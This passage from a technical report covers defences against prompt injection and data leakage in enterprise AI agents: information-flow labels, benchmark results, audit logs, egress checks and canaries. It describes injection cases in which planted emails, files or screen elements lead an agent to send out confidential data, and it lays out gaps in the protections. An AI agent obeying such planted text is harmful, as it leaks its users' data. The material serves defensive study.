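FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no. For example, a yes-or-no answer about whether an email requests a meeting is enough for the planner to decide whether to create a calendar entry. The answer is still untrusted, but an attacker can control only that one choice, so a policy may accept it.

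Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The first four numeric columns show the share of tasks completed with no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent, with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

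The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers judged the benchmark to have scored wrongly. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for an ordinary agent under the same checks. The paper emphasises this eight-percentage-point gain, but a company that now runs an agent without checks would compare FIDES with the first row, which averages 84%. With o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, the gain over the ordinary agent with checks rose to 16 points, so better models help when the obstacle is learning to use variables.

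The count of zero attacks in the last row also depended on how the researchers labeled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This was a reasonable way to test the mechanism, but a company doesn't know which fields future attackers will use.

The paper does not measure the overhead, though it notes that every question to the quarantined model adds a turn. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It notes that CaMeL writes its whole plan in advance, while FIDES calls the planner again for each action, so FIDES makes more planner calls on longer tasks.

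### Proofs, teams of agents and first products

Garby and colleagues wrote a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label. They proved its security properties in Lean, a proof-checking language, and the proofs cover the actual code that calls the model. CaMeL has no comparable proof, and the team found errors in how its software tracked labels. The team's agent, Randori, completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2 while its checks were on, about twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. The benchmark has only 16 banking tasks, so Randori's lead may not hold for other kinds of work.

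*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) also treats the split between two models as one use of information-flow control. Its approach lets a model that has read untrusted text keep calling tools, as long as the labels permit each call. Strict policies still reduced the number of tasks that the paper's implementation completed. Garby and colleagues cite results in which it completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with policies off and 8 with them on, while CaMeL completed 7 with them on.

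Agents that are protected individually can still be unsafe when they work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that an agent running CaMeL could put untrusted text into its request to a second agent. The second agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so its planner read text that CaMeL should have kept from it. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran its own copy, and none with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL made agents less useful, though only modestly with the strongest models. The tests measured how well the system protected its plans. They ran without data policies, so they did not measure whether it would send data to the wrong person.

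Microsoft has begun adding labels to products. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. GitHub's command-line coding agent also has an experimental version of FIDES, and GitHub's connector can attach labels to its results. An issue in a public repository is labeled untrusted, and a file in a private repository is labeled private. An agent that has read both cannot post publicly without approval, which would have stopped Invariant Labs' GitHub attack. The coding agent's checks cover only selected GitHub tools so far. Microsoft plans to propose adding labels to the Model Context Protocol, which would let connectors from different publishers share them.

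### What the proofs cover

Some of these results are guarantees and others are measurements from particular tests.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Untrusted text cannot add a step to the plan | Guaranteed in CaMeL if the planner receives only trusted text |
| The agent does not send data directly to someone outside its list of readers | Guaranteed in FIDES if the labels are correct and the software checks every outgoing channel |
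| Outsiders cannot infer secrets from the agent's choices | Proved in LLMbda if the program changes no labels by exception, apart from what a failure to finish reveals; not guaranteed in FIDES |
| The quarantined model reports an email's content correctly | No guarantee |
| The agent completes the user's task | Measured |

FIDES covers only direct flows of data. If an agent accepts a supplier's offer only when it is cheaper than a competitor's, the supplier can infer from the acceptance that the competitor charges more, even though the acceptance contains no prices. Costa and colleagues decided that preventing this would be too restrictive, because the agent could take hardly any visible action after reading something confidential.

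The condition about outgoing channels is easy to overlook. FIDES normally treats an answer to the user as harmless, but in EchoLeak the data leaked through an image in such an answer. Microsoft suggests treating links that the browser loads as public channels unless their destination is on an allowlist. The label check would then apply to an image's URL as it does to an email.

Agents that click on a screen get much weaker guarantees. Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL fixes the possible steps in advance but must use what is on the screen to choose between them. A fake button on a web page can therefore send the agent down the wrong branch of the plan. Data policies are also hard to write for these agents because "click here" has no fixed meaning. On a benchmark of computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

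### Labels that spread too far

Labels can only become stricter as an agent works, so a long session tends to end with nearly everything restricted. Researchers call this label creep. Microsoft lists it as a limitation of its Agent Framework feature, where one untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes that item from the context.

Splitting work between agents can reduce the problem. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, shared among five agents, and counted the calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. When 4 of the 20 calls were sensitive, sending all messages through a central coordinator raised the share of affected calls by about five percentage points compared with direct connections. Giving the sensitive tools to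 a few dedicated agents often lowered it. For instance, a company could use one agent for price lists and another for suppliers' mail. But labels still spread even in the best arrangement, and more agents mean more connections to monitor. The simulation used no language model and assumed that agents keep every label they acquire, so it shows which arrangements help but doesn't estimate how many calls a company would lose.

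Software can also estimate which inputs affected an output and drop the labels of the others. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels in a test with a small open model, but missed a real flow of data in 3.9% of sessions. It kept the labels in almost all the attack cases. At that rate, a company that runs 1,000 similar sessions a day would have about 39 with a missing label. Most would do no harm, but nobody would know which ones were affected, so the guarantee would no longer hold for any session. *GIF* (2026) makes similar estimates for individual fragments of text and then has a language model decide whether to allow the action, so security again depends on a model's judgement.

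### Deciding what may leave

An agent cannot answer a supplier usefully unless some confidential data can affect its replies, so systems that track data flow need controlled exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* distinguishes declassification, which permits a specified release of sensitive data, from endorsement, which treats selected untrusted data as trusted for one purpose.

*Agent libOS* (2026) draws on older research that sorts release rules by what the system releases, who may approve it, where in the system the release happens and when. A rule might let the agent send the supplier one delivery date, with the manager's approval, through the company's mail tool, once the order is final. The rule should also require a trusted context, so that the supplier's email cannot trigger the release.

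Some of these conditions depend on what the message says. The system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) gives a language model the outgoing text and every record that might have contributed to it. The model answers only "safe" or "blocked", since an explanation might itself leak information. Access to the source records gives it a better chance of recognising reworded data than data loss prevention software, which normally checks only the message, but it can still make mistakes. *Agent libOS* uses such classifiers only to veto a release or send it for further review, so a mistake may delay a harmless email but cannot allow a release that the labels forbid.

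### Wrong labels

The proofs do not show that the labels are correct. Microsoft's Agent Framework treats data from unlabelled tools as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label the price list tool, the agent could send prices to anyone. Microsoft is considering treating such tools as untrusted by default, but that would not protect the prices unless unlabelled data also counted as private. Stricter defaults would also block more ordinary work.

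Even careful labelling involves guesses. Costa and colleagues assume that only an email's sender and recipients may read it, although the sender may have shared the contents more widely. GitHub's connector marks everything from private repositories as trusted, so if an employee pastes a customer's message into a private issue, any instructions in that message become trusted too. Labels copied from the permissions on old shared drives, where nobody remembers who was supposed to have access, will carry over any errors in those permissions.

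### When the email determines the plan

The designs work best when the user's request alone determines the steps. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by hand and found that the steps depended on retrieved data in 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but in about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. In *Agent-Sentry*'s tests, CaMeL completed none of the tasks involving GitHub, shopping or daily life, because the planner could not write a complete plan in advance.

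A planner can give the quarantined model a short list of actions, such as "schedule a meeting" or "forward the email", and let it choose one. An attacker can then influence the choice but cannot add actions to the list. This works for routine email, but not when a user tells the agent to do whatever the supplier asks.

In both successful attacks on Randori, the user told the agent to make a payment as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent had endorsed the file because it could not otherwise do the task. Without endorsement, the attack failed, but the number of completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. Garby and colleagues observe that CaMeL and other systems struggle with similar cases, and conclude that labels cannot solve them. *Trident* reaches a similar conclusion about requests to do whatever an email says.

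### Users who approve everything

Most of these systems ask the user for approval when a check fails, so label creep leads to a stream of requests, many about harmless messages like the delivery date. Willison warns that people who see too many such requests start agreeing to all of them. Microsoft likewise says that constant approvals make people less vigilant, although its own products fall back on them. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests the concern is justified.

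Labels can make approval requests more informative. A normal request shows a tool call and leaves the user to find the danger in it. Software that uses labels can show that a message to a supplier draws on the internal price list, which the supplier is not allowed to see. Microsoft's sample rule names the people who would gain access, though the company admits that approvals in Agent Framework are still coarse. Costa and colleagues did not test how people respond to such requests, so it is unclear how much the extra detail helps.

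For its most sensitive data, a company can configure the software to refuse instead of asking for approval. Nobody could approve the release of the price list by mistake, but the manager would have to write some replies about delivery dates by hand.

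## Logs, outgoing traffic and planted decoys

Data can still leave the company when a provenance label is wrong or a user approves a message without reading the warning. The company then has to find out what left, who received it and why the agent sent it, and ordinary access logs are not enough for that.

### What an investigator needs

To reconstruct a leak, an investigator needs these records:

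- the user's request, because a tool call can look suspicious only in comparison with what the user asked for
- each item the agent retrieved and its source, such as an email's sender
- each tool call with its arguments, such as the recipient and the attached file
- the identity used, meaning the user, the agent and the account whose permissions applied
- the network result, meaning which server received the data, how much it received and whether it accepted the transfer

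Every record from a session should carry that session's identifier. Without one, the investigator has to match records by time, which is unreliable if the purchasing manager was answering mail by hand while two agent tasks ran under the same account. Notes in the agent's memory need the identifier too, since a poisoned note may take effect a month after the session that created it.

Here is an invented example, with the records from four systems already joined.

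| Time | Recorded by | Entry | Session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02:11 | Assistant | Manager asks for a summary of this week's supplier emails | 7F3A |
| 09:02:14 | Mail server | Agent, using the manager's account, opens 14 messages; the ninth is from a new sender | 7F3A |
| 09:02:20 | Shared drive | Agent, using the manager's account, opens a steel supplier's contract (84 KB) | 7F3A |
| 09:02:26 | Mail server | Agent, using the manager's account, sends the new sender a message with one attachment | 7F3A |
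| 09:02:27 | Mail gateway | The new sender's server accepts 115 KB | 7F3A |
| 09:02:33 | Assistant | Agent displays a summary of 14 emails | 7F3A |

Each line in the logs looks normal. New suppliers write every week, and the manager often opens contracts and sends attachments to other companies. In the mail server's log, the outgoing message looks like a reply to someone who wrote first.

The manager asked only for a summary, which required neither the contract nor an outgoing message. The problem shows in the sequence of events, because the agent opened one supplier's contract and emailed a different company six seconds later. Email encoding makes an attachment about a third larger, so the 115 KB message is about the size expected if the 84 KB contract was attached.

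The order of events doesn't prove that the ninth email caused the leak, since the agent could have simply made a mistake. The investigator can read that email, then rerun the task in an isolated copy of the system, several times with the email and several times without it. If the agent opens the contract only when the email is present, the cause is fairly clear. This test requires the retrieved text and the exact model version, so the company should record both. The monitors that look for unusual sequences of tool calls can use the same records.

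### Where the records come from

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording a request as it passes through different programs. Each step becomes a span, which has a start time, an end time and a link to the step that led to it. All the spans for one request share a trace identifier. The standard's conventions for generative AI define spans for running an agent, calling a model and executing a tool, so products from different vendors can produce compatible records.

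The conventions make it optional to record prompts, tool arguments and tool results, because these are often large and sensitive. Without them, the trace for the example would show that the agent called a mail tool at 09:02:26, but not whom it wrote to or what it attached. A trace usually covers a single request, but the context window can hold text from earlier ones, so the investigator also needs an identifier for the whole conversation.

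These traces contain only what the agent's software reports, so they would not have shown the recipient that the postmark-mcp connector secretly added.

AgentSight, a research tool that Yusheng Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, collects its records through the operating system. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets a small program observe system activity without changes to the observed software. AgentSight reads the agent's exchanges with the model at the point where the encryption library handles them as plain text. It separately records which programs start, which files they open and which connections they make, then matches the two sets of records. The researchers measured an overhead of less than 3%. This approach works only on machines the company controls. It is most useful for coding agents, which can start a script whose individual actions never appear as tool calls.

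Purview, Microsoft's compliance product, keeps an audit log of who used Microsoft 365 Copilot, when, and which files and messages it drew on. The text of the questions and answers is stored elsewhere, so investigators have to retrieve it separately. In 2025 Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that Copilot could sometimes summarise a file without the log showing that it had opened it. Microsoft fixed this that August. An access record is more dependable if the software that fetches the file writes it, because nothing in the prompt can affect it there.

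### Agents in a provider's cloud

When an agent runs on a provider's servers, the company's network logs show a laptop exchanging encrypted traffic with that provider. They don't show the pages the agent requested, as in ShadowLeak. Unless the provider exports records of them, the company also can't see the complete prompt, the programs the agent ran in its sandbox or any later processing. A record that ends with the agent's answer would have missed the ReLeak attack that sent data out minutes later.

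The provider may also use suppliers the customer has never dealt with. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reports that a security incident at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, exposed some chats with the assistant in Notion, a workspace product. A Notion customer could have kept complete logs of its own systems and still found no trace of the incident.

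A company can see more of what an agent does if it runs the agent's software itself and rents only the model. The model's tool calls then go to the company's machines, which can record and check each one before running it. The model provider still receives every prompt. With a ready-made assistant, the company has to negotiate for records of outgoing requests or accept that it won't have them.

### What full logging costs

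A complete log is another copy of the company's most sensitive text. If an agent reads the payroll file and the log stores the result, anyone with access to the log can read salaries, even without permission to open the file. Employees also lose some privacy because the log contains everything they asked the assistant, including any questions about their health or a dispute with a manager.

Thieves can take logs too. In November 2026 an intruder broke into NEAR AI, which runs models and agents for customers. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) lists the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents among the stolen data. Logs also exposed two other customers' access keys, which the company revoked.

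Some of this exposure is avoidable, because each prompt repeats the history before it and a log that saves every prompt in full stores the same text many times. If an agent makes 200 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, saving every prompt in full stores about 20 million tokens, while saving only the new text stores 200,000. The log also has to record each point where the software shortened the history, or nobody can reconstruct what the model received.

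A company can remove passwords before writing the log, delete the text after a month and keep the rest of the log for longer. It could also replace each document with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents, which can later confirm which version the agent read. But a fingerprint is useless if the attacker's email has disappeared from the mailbox, because nobody can recover the text from the fingerprint. Dropping the contents altogether would make detection much worse, as Zavrak's comparison of monitors with and without the contents showed.

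### Checking where a request goes

A destination check can stop a leak before it happens. ChatGPT checks whether a web address is already public, and OpenAI guarantees only that this check prevents the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" while fetching something.

The guarantee does not cover an address the user approves after a warning, or data that leaves by another route. For example, an agent could load a page that passes the check, follow instructions on it and email data out.

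When OpenAI's software detects that a request would send information from the conversation to a third party, it either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. The same mechanism covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's browser.

Links can carry personal data for legitimate reasons. An OpenAI help page gives the example of a car search link that reveals to the search service that the user lives in London. The page also says that ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to websites whose owners have asked OpenAI not to catalogue them. An employee who often works with such sites will therefore see many confirmation requests for harmless links.

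### Approved services that pass data on

Checking the destination covers only the first recipient, which can pass the data on. Teams and Bing, both approved as sources for Copilot's images, fetched outside URLs on request, and private data became public on GitHub through an approved connector.

Other services pass data on as their normal business. OpenRouter gives its customers a single interface to many models and forwards each request to an inference provider, a company that runs the model. The customer's firewall records only the connection to OpenRouter. The community news site anoni.net explains in *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) that requests to such services often pass through more than one intermediary, each of which can read the full prompt and response.

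Customers can restrict requests to providers that promise zero data retention, meaning they do not routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. The settings are easy to misunderstand because turning off training in an OpenRouter account excludes providers that train on customers' data, but not those that only store it.

Even OpenRouter could not be sure where every request went. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) describes work to check network paths for providers that may be forwarding requests to third parties. In November 2026, OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for a particular model). It withdrew some of those labels only as a precaution, so not all 125 were proven violations.

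An allowlist is stricter if each entry names an account and an action as well as a domain. An entry that allowed file uploads only to the company's own account would have blocked the Claude Cowork attack. No allowlist can control what an approved recipient does with the data, but a company can plant decoys in the data and see where they turn up.

### Canaries

A canary is fake data planted so that its use or appearance elsewhere reveals a leak. A common kind is a working access key to an empty cloud account. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the key, so any login with it is strong evidence that someone has accessed the place where it was planted.

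A decoy key can raise an alarm soon after it is stolen. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot User-Agent*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) describes decoy servers holding fake keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Over six days, thieves took 53 keys and tried to use them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of each theft. These thieves were scanning the web for exposed keys, so no company's agent was involved.

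Decoy documents are better at catching bulk theft than the theft of one file. If a share c of the documents on a drive are decoys and a thief takes n documents at random, the chance of taking at least one decoy is about

P = 1 − (1 − c)^n.

If 1% of the documents are decoys, a thief who takes 200 documents has an 87% chance of taking at least one decoy. The chance drops to 1% if the thief takes only one document, and is lower still if the planted email asks the agent for a particular contract.

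A company's own agents make decoys harder to use. An assistant that searches the shared drive will open decoys during ordinary work, so an alarm triggered by every read would be nearly useless. The assistant might also quote a decoy's fake price to an employee. Hiding the decoys from the agent would solve both problems, but a misled agent wouldn't find them either. It makes more sense to raise the alarm when a decoy appears in an outgoing tool call or when someone outside uses it.

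### Identifiers hidden in text

Raz and colleagues designed canaries for documents that people or malicious programs upload to AI services. Each document contains a hidden identifier that stays in the text when someone copies and pastes it. A filter in front of the AI service extracts the identifier and can block the document before the model reads it.

The system has two modes. The first hides the identifier in existing documents using three layers: unusual space characters, invisible characters, and letters from another alphabet that look the same as the originals. The second uses a small language model, GPT-2, to write a fake document whose choice of words encodes the identifier, then adds invisible characters and lookalike letters. Each layer holds the whole identifier, so the filter can detect it if any one layer survives.

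The identifier is a 128-bit code computed from the company's secret key and the file's name. If ten million identifiers are registered, the chance that a random code matches one of them is at most

10⁷ × 2⁻¹²⁸ ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻³².

False alarms from chance matches are therefore not a practical concern, whereas the classifiers would flag thousands of harmless documents a day. But an employee who innocently uploads a marked file will set off the alarm.

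The researchers tested each mode on 100 texts. The table shows how often the filter recovered the identifier.

| What happened to the text | Marked existing documents | Generated decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, pasting and reformatting | 100% | 99% |
| Routine clean-up by software | 100% | 99% |
| Deliberate removal of hidden marks | 0% | 97% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0% | 0% |

According to the paper's abstract, all methods achieved full recovery after routine clean-up, but the detailed results don't support this for each method alone. Recovery fell to 0% for both unusual spaces and invisible characters, and the marked documents remained recoverable only because the lookalike letters survived. Adding layers can also reduce recovery. When the researchers added unusual spaces to the generated decoys, recovery after deliberate removal fell from 97% to 0%, because the removal deleted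 the spaces and damaged the text that the filter needed to decode the wording.

The last row matters most for enterprise agents because much of their work is rewording text. In the invented log, a filter on outgoing mail could have recognised a marked contract if the agent had attached it, but not if the agent had summarised it in the message, because the summary would not have contained the marks. A fake access key is less vulnerable to rewording because a thief needs it intact to use it.

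Raz and colleagues also tested the system against simulated ransomware that used a language model to examine a victim's files. Both modes blocked the upload of marked documents before the ransomware encrypted anything. The blocking depended on a filter between the ransomware and the model, so a thief who runs a model on their own computer avoids it. For outside AI services, the design relies on either the vendor or a company proxy to do the checking.

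### Dragos's two million prompts

The industrial security company Dragos used canaries, or planted decoys, to test the companies that process prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports three breaches of providers, theft of prompts and disregard of zero-retention settings. From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. The canaries included AWS keys, passwords, server names and web addresses that existed nowhere else (Cornelißen, 2026, *Dragos*), so if someone used one, the team could tell which prompt it had come from.

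In the largest breach described in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026), attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Roughly 200 of the planted AWS keys were in those requests. Within hours, the attackers were trying some of them out. They also looked for other credentials and attempted to add user accounts of their own. The earliest of the three breaches dated from mid-July, and none of the providers knew about theirs until Dragos told them. The attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the providers handled them alongside the decoys.

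Some of the stolen requests carried a zero-retention flag, an instruction to the provider not to keep the prompt. The flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside, as Moore noted, because the provider still has to read the prompt to process it, and an intruder on the server can read it then.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On some reselling marketplaces, the lowest bidder handles the request and can read and keep the prompt. Dragos traced some sellers to what looked like home internet connections, and those sellers tried to log in to its test servers. Systems at a Chinese AI lab extracted web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention.

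An opened web address is weaker evidence than a used key, because a link scanner could have opened the address but would not explain attempts to create new users in an AWS account. The Chinese developer MiniMax said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted addresses from some forwarded requests, including ones marked for zero retention, saved them in a log and automatically visited some of them. MiniMax said it had found no disclosure of prompts or responses to third parties apart from those visits, and it turned the system off on the affected routes. Its explanation is plausible, since security software often opens links to check them, but storing addresses from zero-retention requests still conflicts with what customers had been promised. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised customers to treat confidential information they had sent to three of those models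 as already exposed.

The study's count of three breaches is a minimum, so it cannot show how common theft is. A canary reveals a thief only if the thief uses it, and someone who read the prompts for business plans but ignored the keys would have gone unnoticed. Providers have since disclosed their own incidents. Together AI's *Security event* (2026), for example, concerns some of the prompts customers submitted in June and July.

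Dragos demonstrated theft and misuse of prompts at AI providers and resellers. The study involved no planted instructions and no agent that misused its access, so it does not show how often prompt injection succeeds. The findings matter to companies that use agents because an agent's prompt can contain a week of supplier emails and the contracts it has opened. A compromised server at a provider can expose all of this data even if the provider's agents handle it safely.

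Dragos recommends that developers plant canaries in their own prompts and treat any use of one as an incident. A company could give each provider a different fake key, so that a login with one would identify the provider whose prompts contained it. But the agent might also have sent the key out in a tool call or tried the key itself. If the key appears in the joined log only in prompts, and not in the agent's tool calls or answers, the leak more likely came from the provider or one of its suppliers.
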